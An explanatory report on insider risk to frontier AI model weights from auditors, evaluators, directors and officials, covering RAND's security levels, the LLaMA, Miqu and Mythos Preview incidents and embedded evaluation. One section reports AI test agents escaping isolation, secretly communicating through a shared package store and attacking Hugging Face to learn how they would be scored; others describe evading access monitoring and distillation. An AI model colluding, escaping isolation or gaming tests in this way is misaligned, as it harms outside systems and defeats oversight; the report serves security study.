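# Insider risk to AI model weights from directors, auditors, evaluators and officials

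## What model weights are and who outside the developer gets access

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, usually keep the weights secret because anyone who copies the file can run the model. But the leading developers are also opening their systems and records to more board members, auditors, safety evaluators, regulators and government testers. These are privileged outside parties, people who are not on the developer's staff but have access that the public does not.

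There is a good case for giving outsiders access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely contains enough detail to show whether a model is safe, that much of the rest is legitimately confidential, and that other industries have had poor results from letting companies assess themselves. So someone independent has to examine the confidential material.

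Insider risk is the chance that authorised access leads to harm, whether through intent, carelessness or a stolen account. It applies to an outside auditor with a login as much as to the developer's own engineers. Other fields faced this problem long before AI companies did, and bank supervisors, audit regulators and intelligence contractors have all lost secrets entrusted to them.

### Why nobody can recall a copy

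To run a language model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, which are also numbers, in a fixed sequence of steps. The design of these steps is called the model's architecture. The result is a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights start out random. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that makes the correct next token more probable. The trained weights therefore contain what the model has learned.

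RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for a study of how to protect weights from theft. It concentrated on weights because they are the product of the data, research and computing that make a frontier model hard to build. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that work and expense, and needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the file. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under five dollars for about 750,000 words.

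A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A leaked password can be changed and a software flaw can be patched, but a stolen copy of the weights runs without any connection to the developer, who cannot shut it down or update it. Each copy is as good as the original and can be copied again. A court can order one holder to delete the file, but it cannot find every holder. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had already leaked irreversibly.

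Most of a developer's safeguards run on its own servers, so they do not protect a stolen copy of the weights. These include filters on questions and answers, monitoring of accounts for abuse, and the ability to ban users. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the weights, but further training can weaken it. RAND judged that a thief could readily abuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring".

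The only natural defence model weights have against theft is their size. An engineer can remember an architecture and take it out of the building that way, as RAND points out, but the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, which is too much to memorise or photograph from a screen. They have to be copied through a computer, which can be set up to block the transfer, measure it or raise an alarm. This protection is irrelevant when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can download them.

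### The ladder of access

Outsiders' access varies widely, from reading about the model to holding a copy of its weights.

The lowest level of access is to reports and briefings. A director reads board papers, a regulator receives a risk assessment, and an auditor interviews staff and reviews records of who decided what. No one can steal weights this way, but information that would help a thief can leak, such as security test results, a list of unfixed faults, the names of the people who administer the storage, or the model's architecture. When RAND's experts scored methods of attack, they counted one as successful if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if the attacker did not yet have them, so stealing a security report could count.

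At the next level up, the outsider queries the model and reads its answers as a customer does, though sometimes before the public can. Evaluators call this black-box access because they see only the model's outputs. The weights never leave the developer's servers. An outsider who collected enough answers could train another model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation. RAND includes it among the 38 attack methods in its study, though its experts were very unsure how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. Distillation produces an imitation of the model and does not give the outsider the original weights.

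At the next level of access, the outsider queries a model with its safeguards removed. Evaluators want this because they often need to measure what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards, and a refusal shows only that the safeguard held on that occasion. The weights still stay where they are, but the login is now far more useful to a thief, because it gives much of what a stolen copy would for as long as the account works. The developer can watch the account and close it, which it could not do with a copy.

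Some evaluators also have grey-box access, which lets them see internal signals such as token probabilities, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or intermediate values from its calculations. This access exposes trade secrets and gives an imitator more material to work with, but it does not give anyone the weights file. White-box access covers the model's full internals. Its risk depends on whether the developer runs the evaluator's analyses on its own machines and returns only the results, or lets the evaluator handle the weights directly.

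An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with access like an employee's, which may include a company laptop, a building pass, the internal chat and the code. This is the first of these kinds of access that can make theft of the weights possible, depending on what the evaluator's account can read. RAND observes that most uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file, so a developer can let someone work on site and still keep the file out of reach. That takes deliberate work, and a badly configured account can still expose the file.

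At the highest level of access, the outsider holds a copy of the weights. RAND calls this on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model independently, and lists it among the settings that a developer must protect. That copy is only as safe as the recipient's computers and staff, because the developer's own defences do not protect it.

Only the top two levels of access allow theft of the weights, and a desk does so only if the account that comes with it or the machines around it can reach them. The lower four expose secrets that may help a thief. The levels are ranked by closeness to the weights file, which doesn't always match the danger. An auditor who has never used the model but carries a list of its unrepaired security holes could do more harm by losing a laptop than an evaluator who has spent a month asking the model questions.

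### Three routes to harm

Access leads to harm by three main routes, and they call for different defences.

A willing insider misuses authorised access to sell what they can see, publish it or pass it to a government. RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion, planting a candidate in a job, and what it calls "organizationally approved access". Someone who gives in to blackmail also counts as a willing insider, because the authorised person still takes the data. Vetting and supervision can help prevent this, as can anything that makes copying the data hard for everyone, however trustworthy.

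Attackers can use an outsider's access without the outsider doing anything wrong. They might trick an auditor into revealing a password, or break into the mail server of the auditor's employer, and then read whatever the auditor could read. The intruder looks like the auditor to the developer's systems. Vetting the auditor does not prevent this, and the developer may have little say over the security of a law firm, a ministry or a small research non-profit. RAND treats vendors who hold a company's information as a separate attack route.

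Access can be left open by mistake, before any attacker is involved. Someone sets a permission too wide, copies sensitive files to a less protected place, or forgets to close an account when a contract ends. RAND lists the first two as ways around an otherwise sound security system. The usual remedies are least privilege, which means giving each person only the access a task needs and only for as long as needed, and offboarding, which means removing a person's accounts, devices and passes when they leave or change role. Organisations skip these steps partly because they are tedious.

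The routes often converge. An account that nobody closed is a good target for thieves because its owner has stopped watching it. The final step is exfiltration, which means moving data out of the systems where it is meant to stay. At that point, it may make no difference whether the person moving the data is an auditor, a burglar or a former contractor. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who can pass for insiders.

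### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, which rank systems by the strongest kind of attacker they can probably withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Many hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort, or with no particular target | Many lone professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
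| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | The top cyber-capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The most capable states, with a dedicated team for one target |

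The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 has every protection that RAND lists for SL1 to SL3. The important boundary for outside access is between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, a company keeps the weights on servers and off laptops, tracks copies across its network and logs every sensitive interaction. But RAND excludes insiders from the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, even though it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could therefore meet SL2 in full and still have no effective defence against a dishonest evaluator with a staff account.

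RAND's recommendations begin to address insiders at SL3, where they focus on the attack surface, meaning all the people, accounts, machines and places through which an attacker could reach a target. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who holds that against a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The company gives fewer people authorised access to the weights, has them work through software that makes copying difficult, and requires several people to approve the most sensitive actions. At SL4 it adds hardware that enforces an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave the weight store in a given time. The cap gives strong protection to a file of several terabytes but none to a ten-page report.

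RAND's discussion of insiders mainly concerns the developer's employees. The same reasoning applies to outsiders with comparable access, because the risk depends on what people are permitted to access rather than who employs them. Officials raise a further difficulty because RAND's analysis mostly concerns foreign states that try to steal weights in secret. RAND cautions that a company will find it significantly harder to protect its weights in a country whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations at home. It offers its security levels as a guide for security teams, not as a formal standard that a company can pass.

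### The White House accord of September 2026

SL3 calls for fewer people near the weights, but developers are adding people around them, partly because of promises they have made to the United States government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

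Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against the model hacking into systems or reaching them in unintended ways.
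2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole, receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that repairs happen.

Employees can staff the first two layers. The other two bring in outsiders, whose duties put them close to sensitive material even if neither ever sees a weight. An auditor has to learn where controls fail to judge whether they work, and the committee then receives those findings and learns which problems the company has not yet fixed. This information is on the lowest rung of the ladder, but it is some of the most useful there to a thief.

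The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that no one announced any way to enforce them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the pact as industry self-regulation, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called only "a start".

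On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, and the meeting produced a timetable. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company has a few weeks to decide what its auditor may see, on whose computers, and who will close the auditor's accounts afterwards.

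It is therefore unsettled how much access the new auditors will get, and advocates of auditing want them to see far more than reports. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff and examine model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, with more access for audits meant to give more confidence. They define four levels of assurance, the lowest of which matches the best current practice. They recommend that the companies closest to the frontier soon move to the next level, which involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's word. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggest that some material go only to part of the audit team, on the company's site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or reach the auditors only as an AI-written summary. Still, greater access that lets auditors give stronger assurance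 also leaves them holding more information that could leak.

### What a wider circle does to the odds

A short calculation gives a sense of the cost of each added person. Let p be the chance that any one person with access is compromised within a year, by whichever route. The chance that this person gets through the year safely is 1 − p. If one person's luck has no bearing on another's, the chance that all n people get through is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one compromise is:

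1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person with access has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance of at least one compromise among 50 people that year is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. The 0.5% is invented for this example and is not an estimate for any company. With 80 people the chance is 33%, so adding 30 people, each very probably harmless, raises the risk by 11 percentage points. Over three years, with the same group and the same yearly chance per person, the figures become 53% and 70%.

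Independence is a shaky assumption for outsiders. Suppose the thirty newcomers all work for one audit firm and keep their files on one server, so that they are compromised together or not at all. If the server has a 5% yearly chance of a break-in, the total yearly chance of a compromise is 26% rather than 33%, but a single break-in exposes what all thirty of them know.

Some people with access are more likely to be compromised than others. One person with a 10% chance of compromise adds as much risk as twenty-one people with a 0.5% chance each, so one careless newcomer can add more risk than a large group of careful people. An attacker who can choose a target will look for that person.

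The formula also treats every compromise alike, though the ladder shows how much their consequences differ. If the people counted only read reports, 33% is the chance that some confidential paper gets out, but if each of them can copy the weights alone, it is the chance that a thief gains access to the weights. Two-person authorisation, which requires a second person to approve any sensitive action, sharply lowers the chance of a thief gaining that access, because the thief must compromise two people.

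## Three models that reached strangers through approved outsiders

In early 2023 Meta let outside researchers download the weights of a language model called LLaMA, and within days the files were on public file-sharing networks. In January 2024 an employee of a customer leaked a model made by Mistral, a French AI company. In April 2026 a small group of enthusiasts got into Claude Mythos Preview with help from someone who tested Anthropic's models for a contractor. Anthropic had held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding security holes in software. Meta and Mistral could not get the leaked copies back. On the evidence so far, Anthropic lost control over who was using its model but kept the weights.

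### LLaMA, 2023

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023. The largest version had 65 billion weights, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. Meta let the people it approved download the weights, so each of them held a complete copy, whereas companies such as OpenAI kept their best models on their own servers and let people send questions to them.

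Applicants filled in an online form, and Meta said it would decide case by case, CyberScoop reported. Researchers, government officials and members of civil society could qualify, according to Boughedda's report on the leak for the financial site Investing.com. Meta wanted them to study the known faults of language models, such as bias, toxic comments and false statements. Some of that research needs the weights, because researchers have to look inside the model or train it further.

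On a Friday in early March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta could not stop the downloads by getting one server shut down. Someone also filed a request on the public page for LLaMA's code, asking Meta to add the link there.

The leaker advertised the leak, so Meta did not have to detect it. Boughedda reported that a Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and said the company's goal was to share its models with researchers who could help evaluate and improve them. The download still worked several days later.

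The leak put people who followed the rules at a disadvantage. Researchers at Stanford University had trained LLaMA further to make Alpaca, a version better at following instructions, and they held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta. Anyone using the leaked copy could proceed without consulting Meta. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, open models had so far done much more good than harm, and wide access to LLaMA would probably do the same.

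Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, disagreed in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June 2023 (US Senate, 2023). They were the senior Democrat and Republican on a subcommittee on privacy and technology. They accepted that open models help research and competition, but called the leak predictable and accused Meta of having done no meaningful risk assessment. They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. For example, it would write a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do.

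The senators gave Zuckerberg until 15 June to say how many researchers Meta had approved to hold the weights, how it had vetted them, what it had done to stop the files spreading and whether it had sent any takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model through an API (an interface that lets outside software query a model on the company's servers) or inside a restricted environment that Meta ran itself. This is the most useful question in the letter, because researchers who can do their work on Meta's machines don't need a copy of the weights. The letter is weaker on harm. Four months after the release, its examples of what people had done with LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating app Tinder and the Alpaca chatbot, which its makers had taken down soon after launch because it gave wrong information.

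In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, rather than tightening access.

### Miqu, 2024

The next model to leak was one Mistral had built from Llama 2. Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan the same day. The post did not name the model's maker, but VentureBeat reported that the model took input in the same format as Mistral's models, and that Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at the bank JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

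Quantising a model means rounding its weights to shorter numbers so that the model can run on less powerful computers. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each but 35 gigabytes at half a byte each. The smaller file is much easier to carry away, though the rounding makes the model slightly worse.

Even so, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the leaked model matched or beat Mistral's strongest openly published model in most of the tests that users ran over the next few days, and in one benchmark only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher. GPT-4 was then the most capable model by most measures.

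Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". Mistral had made the model in a hurry in 2023 by retraining Llama 2, so that it could start working with a few selected customers.

The customer had the file itself, so its employee did not need to break into anything. Mensch said Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". He left a comment under the post suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and did not ask Hugging Face to remove the model. He was probably good-humoured about the leak because Mistral gave away other models and had better ones on the way.

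### What a watermark can trace

A watermark in a model's weights is a hidden mark that lets the developer recognise the model, or tell one recipient's copy from another's. The developer can change some of the weights so slightly that the answers stay nearly the same, using a different pattern for each recipient and recording who received which. If a copy turns up in public, the developer looks for the pattern in the file. The developer can also train the model to give an odd answer to a secret question, then put that question to any suspicious model without having the file. If all the recipients get the same mark, it proves whose model it is but does not show who leaked it.

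Mensch did not say which kind of watermark Mistral had used or whether it had led the company to the customer, who may have admitted the leak instead. The watermark did not stop the model from spreading. The file was still on Hugging Face after Mensch's statement, and another user had already converted it back to a more precise number format. The conversion cannot restore the detail that rounding removed, but Labonne expected people to train the model further and improve it.

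LLaMA's files may have held a similar clue. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker, who used the name llamanon, had left in a unique identifier for tracing leaks. The magazine saw no sign in the following days that Meta had acted on it. If this one trade publication's account is right, both companies had some means of tracing their leaks and neither visibly punished anyone.

Even a mark that works perfectly identifies only the recipient whose copy leaked, and that recipient may itself be the victim of a theft. A customer with 500 employees would still have to find out which of them took the file. Marks on recipients' copies don't help if the thief takes the developer's own master copy. The developer also has to find the stolen model before it can check for a mark, and an intelligence service that stole one would have no reason to post it publicly.

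Watermarks are more useful as a deterrent. A recipient who knows the copy is marked, and expects to lose a contract or a job if it leaks, has a reason to protect it. This deterrent depends on the developer enforcing the rules.

### Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic gave outsiders access to Mythos Preview but not its weights. The Next Web reported that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 together with Project Glasswing, which let a limited group of companies use the model on their own software before attackers had anything comparable. About 40 companies took part, including Apple, Microsoft and Google. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old security hole in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox web browser.

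Bloomberg published *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that a handful of people in a private online forum had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. Slashdot, a technology news site, reprinted a longer extract under the same headline. The forum was a private channel on the chat service Discord, whose members hunted for information about unreleased AI models. One member had permission to use Anthropic models and testing software through contract work evaluating the models for another company, which Bloomberg left unnamed for security reasons.

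Besides that permission, the group needed the model's online address, which its members guessed from the format that Anthropic had used for earlier models. They knew the format partly from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that works with several leading AI developers, so a leak at one outside company made it easier to misuse an account that came through another.

The source described the group as curious and not malicious. Its members avoided asking Mythos Preview about cybersecurity and gave it tasks such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also said that the group could access several other unreleased Anthropic models.

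Much of this account rests on one unnamed person, who also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic did not dispute that something had happened. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a computer system that it had set aside for outside contractors. Anthropic works with a small number of these contractors to develop its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company told CBS News that it had found no breach beyond the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems.

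The group had therefore been using the model for at least fourteen days when the public learned of it, and Bloomberg reported that its members still had access. The news came from an informant, and Anthropic has not said publicly that its own monitoring had noticed anything earlier. If the source was right about the websites, the group had worked out which kinds of question would attract attention and avoided them.

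None of this coverage suggests that the weights were exposed. The group had only black-box access, and the model stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic's statement is not conclusive, because the company made it early in an investigation of its own security, but outside specialists read the incident the same way. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security expert Jeff Brown called the incident disappointingly ordinary. He saw a contractor, predictable addresses and shared credentials, but no attempt to extract the model.

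David Lindner, the chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The arithmetic in the previous section supports this. If 3,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of letting a stranger in, the chance of at least one lapse would be 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%.

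The group, though, got in through a contractor's account in a system that predated Project Glasswing, not through any of the 40 companies, so anyone who judged the risk from the list of invited companies would have missed that route. Lindner also concluded that if hobbyists had got in, China must already have done so, but his only evidence was the hobbyists' success.

Least privilege would probably have prevented the incident. The contractor's worker needed some Anthropic models to evaluate them, but nothing in the reports suggests that the work required Mythos Preview. If the account had opened only the models in the current assignment, guessing the address would not have given access to Mythos Preview. A secret address is poor protection because people can guess it, and the company cannot easily change it once somebody has passed it on.

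### A lost file and a borrowed login

A developer that finds an intruder using a hosted model can close the account, change the address and read the log of the intruder's queries. It can also turn the model off for everyone. Anthropic did this in June 2026, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had ordered the company on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic found the order hard to apply selectively. Such an order could not have worked on LLaMA in June 2023, because an unknown number of strangers already had it on their own machines.

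Monitoring also changes how intruders behave while they have access. The Mythos group reportedly kept to harmless tasks because it feared detection. Nobody monitors people who have a stolen copy of the model, so they can ask it whatever they like.

Unauthorised use can still do permanent damage. If an intruder had used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a widely used program, closing the account would not have erased that knowledge, and the flaw would have stayed dangerous until the program's maker found and fixed it. The damage depends on how long the access lasts, how many questions the account allows and what the intruder wants. The Mythos group was careful because it wanted to keep its access, but a spy who needed one answer might not mind losing the account.

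Someone who asks a model enough questions can also train a close imitation on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities this way, according to the OECD incident monitor's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). The developer cannot switch off the imitation, so closing the accounts limits the loss only if it happens early. A single contractor's account could collect far fewer answers than such a network, but it might collect them from a model that the public cannot use.

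### How far the older leaks apply to guarded models

Meta and Mistral gave their model files to approved outsiders, so a researcher or customer who wanted to leak one only had to upload it. A thief would have to get the weights of today's leading closed models out of the developer's own systems, past logs, restricted accounts and, at some companies, egress limits, which a later section covers. The Meta and Mistral leaks did not test defences of that kind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, in the newsletter attacksurfaceai, puts the security of frontier developers at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, the first level meant to stop insiders. That is an outside estimate, and the newsletter also cites several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026 as evidence that basic security was poor.

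Size also protects a frontier model better than it protected LLaMA, because a two-terabyte file is about fifteen times as large. Quantising the model would help a thief by shrinking the file, as it helped whoever shared miqu, but the thief would first need access to the original file and a computer that could process it.

The mild consequences of the LLaMA and miqu leaks are also a poor guide to what would happen if a more capable model leaked. Neither model could do what Mythos Preview did to Firefox, and both companies were willing to publish weights anyway. A developer that believes its model could help someone break into a hospital or a bank has much more to lose from a leak, and so do other people.

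Mensch called the miqu leaker over-enthusiastic, and the people who spread LLaMA seem to have thought that everybody should have it. Mistral's customer does not seem to have had any quarrel with Mistral. Vetting that looks for criminals, debts or foreign contacts would be unlikely to catch people like this. The Mythos group had similar motives, although Anthropic guarded that model far more closely. Approved people could download LLaMA's weights, so a leak meant losing them, whereas those approved for Mythos Preview could only use the model, so Anthropic appears to have lost only control over who used it.

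The older cases therefore apply most directly when a developer still hands over a copy, such as to a government that wants to run a model on its own computers or a customer that will not send its data outside. Recipients do not become more careful because a model is more capable, and a developer that can trace a leak still cannot retrieve the leaked file.

As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed that anyone has stolen the weights of a closely guarded frontier model. There have been other thefts and leaks since miqu:

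- In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, because of a packaging error, according to the OECD's monitor.
- In May 2026 hackers calling themselves TeamPCP stole about 450 of Mistral's internal code repositories and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them. The OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists source code and training data among the stolen material, and Mistral said that its core systems were unaffected.
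- In October 2026 outside researchers from a group called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic acknowledged that they had reached some sales, personnel and IT data, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), but said that they had not reached source code or weights. It also said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before the researchers reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

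In these incidents, intruders obtained code, messages and training data but, as far as anyone has disclosed, no weights. This is weak evidence that weights are better protected than the material around them, because a developer might not notice that someone had copied its weights, or might notice and keep quiet. LLaMA and miqu became public because the people who leaked them wanted an audience, and a thief who wanted to keep the advantage of having the weights would not publish them.

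The Mythos group reached Anthropic's model through an account meant for evaluation work, so a developer's security depends partly on its evaluators' security. In August 2026, after other incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* set rules for partners that run cybersecurity tests on its models. By default, each test must run in an isolated environment whose only internet connection is to the model, and the model's access keys should stay outside that environment.

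## Evaluators with employee-level access, 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 rules for testing partners cover evaluators who work on their own computers. Within two months, the company also had evaluators working on Anthropic's computers, an arrangement it calls embedded evaluation. Because the developer controls the machines, fewer secrets depend on the evaluator's security, but outsiders work close to the code, the staff and the unreleased models.

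### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation partnership on 18 September 2026, with the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It will test models and try to break them, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. The evaluators will have "access comparable to an employee's", so they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about building and releasing it, and question staff directly.

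On 15 October the company added METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), outsiders are given access so that they can read safety-relevant information Anthropic won't publish, then publish their conclusions. Some of that information would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. A third evaluator, SecureBio, was also at work, and Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

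Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the team uses company laptops and internal tools, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. It also reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

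METR's team has the same level of access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Employees differ in what they can reach, so whether the evaluators could copy the weights depends on how strictly Anthropic limits those assessors. What staff tell the evaluators in conversation is harder to protect.

The evaluator's employer does part of the vetting. METR checks the backgrounds and references of people it hires, but these checks are much lighter than a government security clearance. Neither process would be likely to catch an enthusiast like those who spread LLaMA and miqu.

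Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though it says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic also says an evaluator needs to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. METR takes no payment from developers for its independent assessments, though it accepts free use of their models, and it reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Payment mainly affects how frank an evaluator can be, but it also affects the risk of leaks. A firm with a large contract to lose has a strong reason to police its staff, but also a reason to keep quiet if one of them causes a leak.

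Сизов reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell the public about these removals and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information.

The first large assessment published after the announcement was done under a looser rule. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential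 information that could speed up its competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Redaction keeps secrets out of the published report but does not change what the evaluators know or keep in their files. It also prevents the public from checking the conclusions. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that many details of the arrangement were still unsettled.

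### Six days at OpenAI

METR had already tried a shorter version of this work at OpenAI in the summer, after a security incident. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mostly to find clues about how OpenAI's test would score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the outside account of the incident.

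Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part in the attack, and was OpenAI using them only for testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
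5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned repairs. A customer or regulator might most want an outsider to assess these topics.

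The investigators received the agents' message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. To analyze the material, they used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, free of charge and without its filters on hacking topics. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers as well.

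METR's visit to OpenAI was planned for two days, and its findings would have been less reliable if it had stopped there. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196. The investigators had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent. By the end, METR estimated that it had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

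OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to the company had contained more than a hundred, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that, apart from removals the report mentions, OpenAI took out nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that its judgement calls over drafting and redactions were influenced by knowing that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, though it stood by its conclusions.

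Nobody on the team needed the weights. The most sensitive things they handled were the model's raw reasoning, which a competitor could learn from, and a version of the model without its usual restrictions. OpenAI decided where and for how long the team could access both.

### How METR guards what it learns

In March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed several new weaknesses. METR has therefore known where the monitoring was weak at two rival developers, which is unusual for such a small organisation. That knowledge would be useful to a thief even after the developers had repaired some of the faults.

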